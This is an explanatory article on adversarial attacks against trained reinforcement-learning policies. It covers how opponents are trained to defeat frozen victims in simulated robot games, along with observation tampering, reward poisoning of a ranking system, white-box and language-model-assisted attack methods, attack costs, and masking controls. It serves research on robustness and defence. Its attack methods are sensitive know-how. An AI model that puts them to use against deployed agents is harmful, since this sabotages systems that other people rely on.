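# Adversarial and erratic opponents in reinforcement learning: how other agents' behaviour defeats a trained policy

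## What does a trained policy assume about the agents around it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The program observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the program to raise its scores. This method has produced programs that play Go and Atari games at a superhuman level, move robot arms and steer cars. The surroundings often include other agents, human or artificial, and what the program learns then depends on how they behaved during training. Agents that behave differently later can make it fail at a task it seemed to have mastered.

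This is partly a security problem, because somebody may want the program to fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point to driving, negotiation and automated trading as areas where a learned program shares its environment with parties who have their own interests. They add that even where nobody is hostile, an opponent trained to defeat a program can uncover failures that ordinary testing misses.

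### Reward, return, policy, value

At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one game, say, or one drive), usually with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal scored ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a goal scored immediately, so the agent does better by scoring soon.

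A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. It may give one action for each situation or a probability for every available action. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights to increase the expected return. A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given state. In a game that pays out only at the end, every earlier position has a reward of zero, so the agent needs a value function to tell a winning position from a losing one. But the return from a position also depends on what the other players do next, so a value function learned against one set of opponents estimates the return against those opponents. Programs that search ahead before moving use the same kind of estimate.

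Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. This model has only one decision-maker, so any other agent has to be treated as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) adopted a more general model from game theory. A two-player *Markov game* has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that depends on both players' actions, and a reward function for each player. A Markov decision process is the special case in which the second player has only one action. In a zero-sum Markov game, one player's reward is the other's loss.

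Every Markov decision process has a policy that does at least as well as any other from every state. Many Markov games have no such policy because, with a second player, "performance depends critically on the choice of opponent", as Littman writes. For example, always playing rock beats an opponent who always plays scissors but loses to one who always plays paper. Game theory's minimax criterion therefore judges each policy by how it does against the opponent that is worst for it, and prefers the policy whose worst case is best.

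Deep reinforcement learning mostly does something else. It maximises an average,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[\,G(\pi, o)\,\right],$$

where $G(\pi, o)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ against opponent $o$, and $D$ is the mix of opponents that the policy meets in training. That mix might be scripted players, or past copies of the policy itself (self-play). An opponent that $D$ leaves out does not appear in the formula at all. So the "assumption" that a trained policy makes about other agents need not be a belief stored somewhere in the network. It's a missing term in the objective. The policy may still cope with strangers, since neural networks do generalise, but nothing in training checked that it would.

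### A runner and two blockers

An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. A runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The blocker either stands upright or lies on the ground, and the runner either swerves or runs straight. Suppose that the runner's chances of winning are these:

| | Blocker upright | Blocker prone |
|---|---|---|
| Runner swerves | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Runner goes straight | 0.6 | 0.7 |

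Suppose also that 99% of the blockers in training stand upright and the other 1% lie down. Swerving then wins $0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.892$ of the time, and running straight wins $0.99 \times 0.6 + 0.01 \times 0.7 = 0.601$. Training settles on swerving because it wins more often against this mix of blockers. Against a blocker that always lies down, the trained runner wins only 10% of races.

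A runner that can see the blockers could swerve around upright ones and run straight at prone ones, which would raise its average to 0.898. That is 0.006 better than always swerving, and this gain is the only incentive training offers for learning the distinction. With no prone blockers in training, there is no incentive. A policy can therefore have a large weakness even when its training score looks nearly perfect.

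A runner trained by the minimax criterion, and unable to see the blocker in time, would behave very differently. It would swerve at random in one race out of nine and otherwise run straight, winning 0.633 of its races whatever the blocker did. Against the usual crowd of upright blockers that is a bad bargain, some 26 fewer wins in every hundred races. An algorithm that maximises the average has no reason to accept it. (The distance between what a policy could guarantee and what its worst opponent leaves it is its exploitability.)

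The example is modelled on a real experiment in You Shall Not Pass, a game between two simulated humanoid robots in which the runner wins by reaching the finish line and the blocker wins by preventing this. Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker against one fixed runner. The blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the runner's ordinary opponent.

The reward scheme may explain why training left the runner so unprepared. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built the game and trained the runner in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They gave the blocker +1000 if it stopped the runner and was still standing at the end, 0 if it stopped the runner but was not standing, and −1000 if the runner got through. Early in training they added a bonus for keeping the body upright. These rewards encouraged blockers to stay on their feet, so the runner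 presumably met few that could block effectively from the ground. The invented numbers exaggerate how easily the real runner could be beaten. They make lying down enough, whereas the adversary's particular way of lying there mattered.

### Erratic, unfamiliar and adversarial agents

The phrase "behaves differently from the training opponents" covers several situations that are easy to confuse. They differ in what, if anything, shaped the other agent's behaviour.

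An *erratic* agent acts randomly or without purpose. It is not tuned to the victim (the trained policy whose performance may suffer), and any harm it does is an unintended result of its unusual behaviour.

An *unfamiliar but well-meaning* agent, such as a driver from another country, is competent and has an ordinary aim, perhaps even the same aim as the victim, but it learned its habits somewhere else. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in several separate runs with identical set-ups, then swapped partners between runs and compared the returns with those of the original pairs. On one small map of a game called Laser Tag, policies lost an average of 34.2% of their reward when they played with a partner from another run. In two other games the swap did no damage, presumably because those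 games do not require the agents to coordinate. Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem in competitive games. After very long training, their policies did well against particular types of opponent and poorly against others, including opponents that differed only in the random seed of their training run.

An *adversarial policy* is optimised against one particular victim and rewarded when that victim fails. It uses only moves that any player may make, and it need not be good at the game in general. The victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked could already beat a range of opponents, so being used to one familiar partner does not explain their defeats.

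An early experiment by Littman shows how much a policy's win rate can vary with its opponent. He used a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid and trained one player with Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action) against an opponent that moved at random. He then froze the player and tested it. It won 99.4% of its games against the random opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. Finally, he trained a challenger against the frozen player, which won no games against it. Whether an opponent's behaviour is unusual for a policy depends on the opponents it met in training, and this player had met only random play.

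A second Q-learner, which had trained against another learner, won 99.5% against the random opponent and 76.3% against the hand-written one. Like the first, it won 0% against its own challenger, so testing it only against the other two opponents would have made it look robust when it wasn't.

The zeros arise because Q-learning produces a policy that always makes the same move in the same situation, and in this game every fully predictable attack has a perfect defence. They should not be expected in every setting. Littman's own algorithm, minimax-Q, can learn to mix its moves at random. Its two players won 35.0% and 37.5% against their challengers, well above zero but below the even result that an optimal player could guarantee in a fair game. He attributed the shortfall to incomplete learning, and noted that until learning is complete the training opponent still makes a big difference, because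 a strong one takes play into the important parts of the game. Besides the right objective, a policy therefore needs to visit the situations that a hostile opponent would create, and the other players in training have much influence over which situations it visits.

### Tampering with observations or rewards

Adversarial policies came after two other kinds of attack on reinforcement learning, and the three differ in what the attacker needs access to.

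In older research on attacks against trained policies, the attacker altered the policy's observations directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took policies that played four Atari games from the screen image and changed the image slightly before it reached the network. Their method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the network less likely to choose its preferred action, then changes the pixel slightly in that direction. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. A change that small is less than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, and far too little for a person to see. Another variant changed only a few pixels, but strongly, and added a fake ball to the image in Pong.

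An attacker of this sort needs access to the victim's input, which other road users don't have. Gleave and colleagues observe that a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping off the kerb, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Similarly, a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot change how a third party's orders appear. An adversarial policy also works through what the victim observes, but it is limited in the same way, so every observation is a true record of something that happened.

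*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who disrupts the learning process by altering rewards as they pass from the environment to the learner. For example, a malicious seller might post fake purchases and reviews so that a shopping platform's ranking system learns to promote the seller's product. The attacker picks the policy that the learner should end up with, leaves the rewards for that policy's actions alone, and lowers the rewards for all other actions until the chosen policy looks best. The attacker has to interfere only when the learner chooses a different action, which happens less often as learning proceeds, so a good learning algorithm reduces the amount of interference needed.

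Poisoning also does lasting damage, because the agent has learned a bad policy and will follow it after the attacker has gone. An adversarial policy does not change a frozen victim's weights, so the victim plays as well as before once the opponent is removed.

### Why freeze the victim?

Nearly everything above assumes that the victim has stopped learning. Littman reports in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that his soccer experiment drew criticism for the same assumption, because an agent that kept learning could correct any habit an opponent had begun to exploit, and might not need to randomise its moves. He grants that the sharp line between training and testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want training to produce a "high-quality non-learning artifact", as people expect elsewhere in machine learning.

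The case is stronger for deployed systems. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems, such as autonomous vehicles, normally validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce untested faults. Continued learning has other drawbacks. The agent must suffer some failures before it can learn from them, which is tolerable in a board game but much less so on a motorway, and an agent that still learns from its rewards is open to the poisoning attack. An attacker needs the victim to stay frozen only long enough to train an opponent against it and then play that opponent. A product that receives new weights every few months may well stay frozen for long enough.

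## How is an opponent trained to beat a fixed policy?

A victim that has stopped learning responds to the attacker by the same rule in every game, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like a ball or a slippery floor. The attacker then faces a single-agent problem, which it can solve with ordinary reinforcement learning. Littman trained soccer challengers this way on a small grid in 1994. Gleave and colleagues did it with neural networks and simulated robots, and most later attacks extend their method.

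### Folding the victim into the environment

Take the two-player Markov game described above, and write $\alpha$ for the attacker and $\nu$ for the victim. In state $s$ the attacker chooses an action $a_\alpha$, the victim draws $a_\nu$ from its frozen policy $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and the transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Averaging over the victim's possible actions removes them from the formula:

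$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

(For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an integral replaces the sum.) The reward function absorbs the victim in the same way:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

What remains is a Markov decision process with one decision-maker, whose aim is to find the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises the expected return

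$$J(\pi_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha,\,T_\alpha}[\,G\,],$$

where $G$ adds up the discounted rewards $R'_\alpha$ over an episode. A policy that achieves the maximum is a best response to the victim. Against one frozen opponent such a policy does exist, and the attacker needs nothing more.

In the invented example of the runner and blocker, the attacker needs to know very little. If the frozen runner always swerves, a blocker wins 10% of races standing up and 90% lying down, and it can learn this by trying both and counting its wins. If the frozen runner is the cautious one that swerves in one race out of nine, the blocker wins 36.7% of races either way, so training can't raise its win rate.

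The formulas assume that the victim's choice depends only on the current state, but in three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the victims have recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The reduction still holds if that memory is counted as part of the state, but the attacker cannot see it and so has to learn from incomplete information.

### Learning from wins and losses

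An attacker that knows the game's physics perfectly still doesn't know $T_\alpha$, because the victim's policy is inside it. All it can do is play and record what happens. For a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, that is enough. Suppose that the attacker's network has weights $\theta$. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is then

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; T_\alpha(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

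Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ then eliminates $p(s_0)$ and every $T_\alpha$, since the attacker's weights do not appear in them. The gradient of the expected return $J$ is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the return of the episode. The attacker has everything inside the brackets: its own network, the moves it made and the final result. The victim influences which episodes occur, but the attacker never needs a formula for the victim. With a reward of plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, the update simply makes the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely.

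Done this crudely, learning is slow and erratic, because a good move in a lost game takes the blame along with the bad ones. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the standard algorithm in this line of work, deals with the problem in two ways. It trains a value function alongside the policy and replaces $G(\tau)$ with the *advantage* $A_t$, an estimate of how much better the chosen action was than the attacker's average from that state. It also restrains each update. If $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

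$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective stops rewarding increases in a successful action's probability once it has risen by 20%. This keeps a few lucky wins from changing the attacker's policy too much before it has played more games.

Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers a positive reward for a win, a negative one for a loss or a draw, and nothing before the end of the game. The reward did not depend on blocking, kicking or standing up, so an attacker earned the same reward for winning in a way no competent player would choose as for any other win. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, whereas the victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million.

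### Using the victim's rewards

Plain PPO works from the attacker's own observations and results. Most refinements assume that the attacker can see something more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, assume that it knows the victim's reward at every step, and use this to drop the requirement that the game be zero-sum. Many games aren't. A draw may cost both players the same penalty, and designers often add intermediate rewards, as in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a player may earn them for killing units or collecting resources. An attacker that maximises its own total can then do well on paper without hurting the victim. Guo and colleagues' attacker therefore maximises the difference

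$$V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s)$$

between its own expected return and the victim's. It estimates each value with a separate network, and PPO's clipped expression appears twice in the objective, with a plus sign for the attacker's advantage and a minus sign for the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference is just $2V_\alpha$ and the method has no theoretical edge over plain PPO, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

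In StarCraft II, their attacker won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the plain attack. They attribute the gap to the intermediate rewards, which an attacker can collect in that game with little effect on the victim. If so, the gap is partly due to a poor choice of reward for the plain attack. Rewarding the attacker only for wins would have avoided this problem, but it would also have given the attacker much less feedback to learn from.

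Subtracting the victim's reward also changes the value of a draw. Under Gleave and colleagues' scheme, a draw is as bad as a loss. If both players receive the same penalty for drawing, subtraction cancels the penalties and makes a draw better than a loss. This probably explains why Guo and colleagues' attacker learned to jump to the ground in Sumo Ants, a wrestling game between four-legged robots. A match is a draw if one robot falls from the arena without having touched the other. The attacker avoided defeat in about 88% of matches but hardly ever won, so it exploited a flaw in the rules more than a flaw in the victim.

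Gong, Yang and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, keep the difference of values and add an exploration bonus to the attacker's reward. Two networks start with random weights. One stays fixed while the other learns to predict its output, and the bonus is the prediction error, which is large in situations that training has rarely visited. Both networks take as input a hidden layer of the attacker's network for estimating the victim's value function, rather than the raw state. This should make the bonus favour situations that are new in ways relevant to the victim's expected return.

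Gong and colleagues reason that the bonus leads the attacker to states unfamiliar to the victim. But the bonus measures how rarely the attacker has seen a state, and a victim trained for a billion steps may know that state well. The extra exploration still raised the attacker's win rate from 3% to 27% in Run To Goal Ants, a race between four-legged robots. A version that computed the bonus from raw observations reached only 10%, so most of the gain depended on the estimate of the victim's values.

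### Predicting the victim's next move

Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume a different kind of access: the attacker sees what the victim observes and what it does, but not its network. From recorded games the attacker trains one network to predict the victim's next observation and another to imitate its policy. With both it can estimate how the victim would have responded to a different move. PPO's objective then gains the term

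$$\lambda_t \big(\lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert\big),$$

where $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's actual next observation and action, and the hats mark the predictions for the changed move. The term rewards small changes in what the victim sees that produce large changes in what it does. Huang and colleagues looked for the same thing when they altered pixels, but here the attacker has to bring the change about by moving.

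A large change in the victim's behaviour need not be harmful, and the results suggest that timing matters a great deal. The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on how strongly the attacker's body affects the imitation network's output at that moment. With this weighting, the attacker won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for plain PPO. A constant weight gave no improvement, and weights based on a random measure of influence lowered the win rate to about 40%. In simulated Pong, the full method won 100% of games, compared with 90% for plain PPO.

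The attacker can also receive a prediction of the victim's next action as part of its input. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) train an imitator on the victim's recorded behaviour to make this prediction. The attacker's objective is still the difference between its rewards and the victim's, so the method needs the victim's states, actions and rewards. A second version also trains the imitator to reduce the attacker's return, so that the attacker trains with predictions from a somewhat tougher imitation of the victim.

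The guess may save the attacker from having to work out the victim's habits itself, although in principle it adds no information, because the imitator computes it from a state the attacker can also see. Bui and colleagues tested this by blanking out everything trained attackers could see of the victim. In Sumo Humans, a wrestling match between humanoid robots, the plain attacker's win rate fell from 22% to 0% and that of Guo and colleagues' attacker fell from 36% to 1%. The win rate of the attacker with the basic imitator fell only from 73% to 69%, so it was clearly using the predictions.

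In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, blinding reduced the plain attacker's win rate only from 56% to 48%, but reduced an ordinary blocker's from 38% to 1%. An ordinary blocker has to watch the runner, whereas much of the attack seems to be a routine that works without reacting to the runner.

The next table compares the win rates. Bui and colleagues measured the first four columns over 1,000 games per entry. Gong and colleagues measured the last two over 100 games per evaluation, so differences of a few points in those two columns may be noise.

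| Attacker's wins, % | Ordinary opponent | Plain PPO | Reward difference | Reward difference + tougher imitator | Reward difference (second test) | Reward difference + curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 | 76 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 | 66 | 76 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 | 43 | 46 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Run To Goal Ants | – | – | – | – | 3 | 27 |
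| StarCraft II | – | – | – | – | 96 | 96 |

The two tests of the reward-difference attack agree to within seven points on the four games they share, which is reassuring because results in this field vary a good deal between runs. No refinement is best in every game. The imitator doubles the win rate in Sumo Humans but adds nothing in You Shall Not Pass, and the pattern is roughly reversed for curiosity.

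The plain attack's 56% in You Shall Not Pass is much lower than the 86% reported by Gleave and colleagues, who kept the best attacker from five training runs. Wu and colleagues averaged over eight runs, got a figure just above 50%, and attributed the discrepancy to the choice of initial states. The average is the right figure for comparing algorithms, but a real attacker needs only one policy that works, and can get much of the benefit of a cleverer algorithm by running the plain one several times and keeping the best result.

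### Reading the victim's network

An attacker who has the victim's weights can observe its internal computations as well as its behaviour. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman keep the attacker's objective the same but give the attacker extra observations at each step: the probabilities the victim assigns to its possible actions, the victim's estimate of how well it is doing (its value estimate), and the activations in the last layer of its network. The value estimate is useful because, in a nearly zero-sum game, the attacker's prospects are roughly the victim's with the sign reversed, so the attacker need not learn to estimate them from scratch.

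Casper and colleagues trained attackers against 20 victims in a simulated football game, for 50 million steps each. All three kinds of attacker with inside information about the victim learned faster and ended with higher scores than one without it. The evidence was strongest for attackers that could read the victim's activations ($p$ about 0.00001, against 0.006 for those given only its action probabilities and value estimates). The table above leaves out these results because they were measured in net points per game.

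Wu and colleagues had found no such advantage when they replaced their imitation of the victim with its real network. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues used the network only to calculate the extra term in the objective, and a good imitation is enough for that, whereas Casper and colleagues let the attacker see the victim's internal state during play.

### Letting language models write the reward

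In all these attacks, a person decides what to reward. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses two large language models instead. The first receives a description of the game and its variables and writes several candidate reward functions. For humanoid sumo, these functions might include a penalty for tilting and a bonus for unbalancing the opponent. The system briefly trains an attacker under each candidate and logs the success rates. The second model picks the best candidate, and the system adds that candidate's training record to the prompt for the next round.

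After a few rounds, the attacker trains at length on the winning reward. The method then identifies *critical states*, where a mistake by the victim lowers its return the most. An auxiliary policy chooses in each state whether to keep the victim's action or replace it with a random one. Training adjusts this policy to minimize the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements within set limits. In a final stage, the attacker receives a bonus for small changes in the victim's observations that cause large changes in its actions. This bonus is similar to Wu and colleagues' term but applies only in critical states.

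Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks in several environments. They say that the attacker cannot alter the victim's actions, but their search for critical states overrides those actions. An attacker could do this in a private simulator with a copy of the victim, but could hardly do it against a victim that somebody else is running. Each round of reward-writing also requires several extra training runs, all of which use more games against the victim.

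### Is the cost realistic?

Gleave and colleagues trained their attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. That percentage reflects the length of the victim's training as much as the shortness of the attacker's. Casper and colleagues' football victims trained for only 50 million steps, and so did the attackers. Wu and colleagues stopped training their attacker at 4 million steps in Pong. In You Shall Not Pass, their method reached a 50% win rate after about 11 million steps, while plain PPO took about 20 million.

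Published step counts leave out some of the training. Keeping the best of five 20-million-step runs takes 100 million steps per victim. Gleave and colleagues also chose their training settings partly by a random search over 100 combinations. Running each combination for the full 20 million steps would take 2 billion steps, more than any of their victims had needed, although Wu and colleagues could later reuse the settings without repeating the search.

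These numbers are no great obstacle for an attacker with a copy of the victim. Bui and colleagues used one graphics processor and 35 million steps, plus 10 million to retrain the victim. The original agents had taken about a billion steps on four processors. An attacker can use this method on a published model, or on a game that runs on the player's own computer, as fast as the simulator allows.

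Training is harder when the victim runs on somebody else's server. Each step requires one response from the victim, so at an assumed ten decisions a second, 20 million steps take 23 days of uninterrupted play. Running a hundred matches at once would cut that to under six hours, but might well attract attention. Casper and colleagues point out that a system's designers may limit access, or that experience may be hard to gather, and they count the need for easy querying as a weakness of black-box attacks. Training from scratch in this way is hardly conceivable on a real road, where each failed attempt takes time and may damage a car.

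An attacker cannot always get the extra information, either. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker can know what the victim sees because both players observe the same environment. This is true in Pong, but the robots in You Shall Not Pass also sense the contact forces on their own joints, which an opponent cannot observe. Guo and colleagues argue that a player can infer the other side's rewards from wins, losses and visible statistics. This gives the attacker a plausible estimate, but the developer may have trained the victim on a different reward.

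An attacker without access to the real victim might train against a substitute and hope that the attack also works on the real one. Guo and colleagues found some transfer between victims that differed only in their training settings and initial states. Attacks that exploited a flaw in the rules transferred better than attacks that confused the victim with odd movements, as one would expect, since every victim plays by the same rules.

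Updates to the victim raise a similar difficulty. An attacker trained against a player that always chooses rock will always choose paper, and loses every game once that player switches to scissors. Bui and colleagues prove that a small change in the victim's policy can lower the best result open to an attacker by only a limited amount. If the victim's action probabilities shift by at most $\epsilon$ in any state, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ), the loss is at most

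$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference between the players' rewards in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is over 11,000, while no attacker's return can exceed 100 times $\Delta_{\max}$ in either direction. The guarantee is therefore empty unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0003, and an ordinary software update could easily change a policy by more than that.

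The developer has none of these problems, because it can run as many copies of the victim as it likes, read their activations, override actions in simulation and attack each new version before release.

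## Is odd behaviour enough to defeat a policy?

Adversaries trained in this way often look as if they have learned nothing. In the penalty shootout that Gleave and colleagues used, the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs. The striker then does what MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* calls "a weird little sideways dance" and falls over. This raises the question of whether the goalkeeper needed its 20 million steps of training, or whether any goalkeeper thrashing about on the ground would have had the same effect. If any would, a drunk pedestrian or a broken robot would be enough to make a trained policy fail, without any sabotage. Gleave and colleagues ran several controls to find out, and other groups have since repeated some of them.

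### Four games between robots

All four games come from Bansal and colleagues and take place in a physics simulator. Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. You Shall Not Pass is the race between runner and blocker. In Kick and Defend, the kicker must get the ball between the posts, and the goalkeeper wins if it stays near the goal and the ball doesn't go in. In the two wrestling games, Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, a player wins if it is still standing after its opponent falls.

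The victims were the networks that Bansal and colleagues had published: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Each had trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

The clearest success was the blocker that won 86% of races, 39 percentage points more than the ordinary blocker. Gleave and colleagues evaluated each pairing over 1,000 games, so chance cannot explain the difference. In both the race and the shootout, the adversary never stands up or touches its victim (Gleave 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

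That trick is useless in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents won. Kneeling in a stable position is also a fairly sensible tactic, so these wins are weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than the runner's collapse.

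The sumo results also depend on a change to the rules. In the original game, a fall without contact is a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the player that fell, so that an adversary could win without touching its victim. Bui and colleagues' plain attack won only 22% of matches in Sumo Humans but avoided defeat in 61%. They seem to have kept the original rule, which would explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

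*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent replication by the Safe RL Team, produced a blocker that won about 70% of races. Its adversarial goalkeepers also worked, but differently. The kicker mostly stayed on its feet but failed to kick the ball, and lost when time ran out.

### Flailing and lying still

Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against two untrained opponents to separate the effects of odd and optimised behaviour. One chose every action at random, and the other applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

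How much we can learn from these numbers depends on the game. We learn very little from the ones for Sumo Humans. Bansal and colleagues point out that a humanoid moving at random cannot stand and loses within a few steps, so the match ends before the victim has to cope with any strange behaviour.

You Shall Not Pass is a much better test because a blocker that falls stays in the game and in the runner's view. The runner has to get past a body jerking about on the ground, which is roughly what the adversary looks like to a human, and the runner succeeds more than 99% of the time.

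Kick and Defend is harder to interpret because the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, even if the goalkeeper never moves. The replication's results help because they give each victim's record against several kinds of opponent. The table pairs each victim with the ordinary opponent and the adversary of the same number, and averages the results for the four ants.

| Victim's wins, % | Ordinary opponent | Random | Motionless | Adversary |
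|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, You Shall Not Pass | 49 | 98 | 99 | 30 |
| Kicker 1 | 58 | 62 | 60 | 38 |
| Kicker 2 | 33 | 45 | 41 | 33 |
| Kicker 3 | 39 | 68 | 61 | 18 |
| Sumo Ants (mean of four) | 38 | 68 | 67 | 64 |

All three kickers scored more often against the random and motionless goalkeepers than against a competent one, so any harm from the odd behaviour was smaller than the advantage of facing a goalkeeper that did not try to save the ball. The adversary was far more damaging to kickers 1 and 3, but it did no better than an ordinary goalkeeper against kicker 2, so optimisation did not always find a serious weakness.

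Each kicker also did about as badly against adversaries trained on the other two kickers as against the one trained on it. Kicker 3, for example, scored in 17% or 18% of games against each of the three. The kickers had trained separately, so they may share a weakness that comes from the game or the training method.

The random control may overstate how well the runner would handle a kind of behaviour it had never met. The victims had trained against older versions of their opponents, and the oldest versions presumably moved almost at random. Part of the runner's success may therefore come from early practice at getting past a blocker that moved this way.

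### Blindfolding the victim

An adversary lying on the ground might still win in an ordinary way, by getting under the victim's feet. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim. They left its network unchanged but replaced its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The victim could still sense its own body but not what the opponent was doing.

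Masking the runner's view of its opponent made it do worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, as one would expect when a runner can't see what it has to dodge. Against the adversary, the runner lost 86% of races without masking and won 99% with it. A physical obstacle would have stopped the masked runner too, so the adversary must have been winning by affecting what the runner saw.

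An ideal Bayesian reasoner never expects to do worse by receiving more information, because it can always ignore the extra information. The runner can't ignore the blocker's joints. During training they carried useful information about where the blocker was going, and the runner's network keeps responding to them when they no longer carry that information.

Guo and colleagues repeated the test, blinding the victim to its opponent by setting its observations of the opponent to zero. Against the plain attack, this raised the share of games the victim won or drew from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass, from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, and from 64% to 98% in StarCraft II. In Sumo Humans the share rose only from 65% to 68%, which fits the idea that a kneeling wrestler succeeds partly because it is hard to knock over. Against their own stronger attack in StarCraft II, blinding the victim raised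 the share only from 2% to 24%, so that attacker clearly had ways to win other than confusing the victim.

The Kick and Defend result may also help explain why random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games against sighted kickers. A blind kicker almost never lost to a goalkeeper wriggling on the ground, so poor aim can't easily explain those losses. Seeing a goalkeeper behave strangely probably makes the kicker score less often, even when nobody has optimised the behaviour. This inference is weak because it combines different experiments and because Guo and colleagues' figures include draws.

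Safe RL Team's masking worked as before in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. In the other games, masking made the victims play much worse. Masked kickers scored in about 1% of games against a motionless goalkeeper, compared with 41% to 61% when they could see the goalkeeper.

Safe RL Team attribute this to how each method handled the observations that give the opponent's position relative to the victim. They say Gleave and colleagues updated these values as the victim moved, so that the imaginary opponent stayed in place. Safe RL Team held them constant, so the kicker observed a goalkeeper that moved along with it.

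Nobody had optimised this phantom goalkeeper to do harm, yet it seems to have been worse for the kickers than any adversary. The exact figures need some caution, because the masked kickers' scores varied a lot between goalkeepers they could not see. Some unfamiliar observations are evidently disastrous even when no attacker has chosen them. A real opponent could hardly produce this particular observation, though, since it would have to match the kicker's every movement while keeping its own body frozen.

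### Unusual activations

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victim's *activations*, the numbers that its network computes on the way from an observation to an action. They recorded the outputs of two layers with 64 units each, which gives a vector $h$ of 128 numbers at every time step. They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent. The model describes the data as 20 overlapping clouds of points:

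$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

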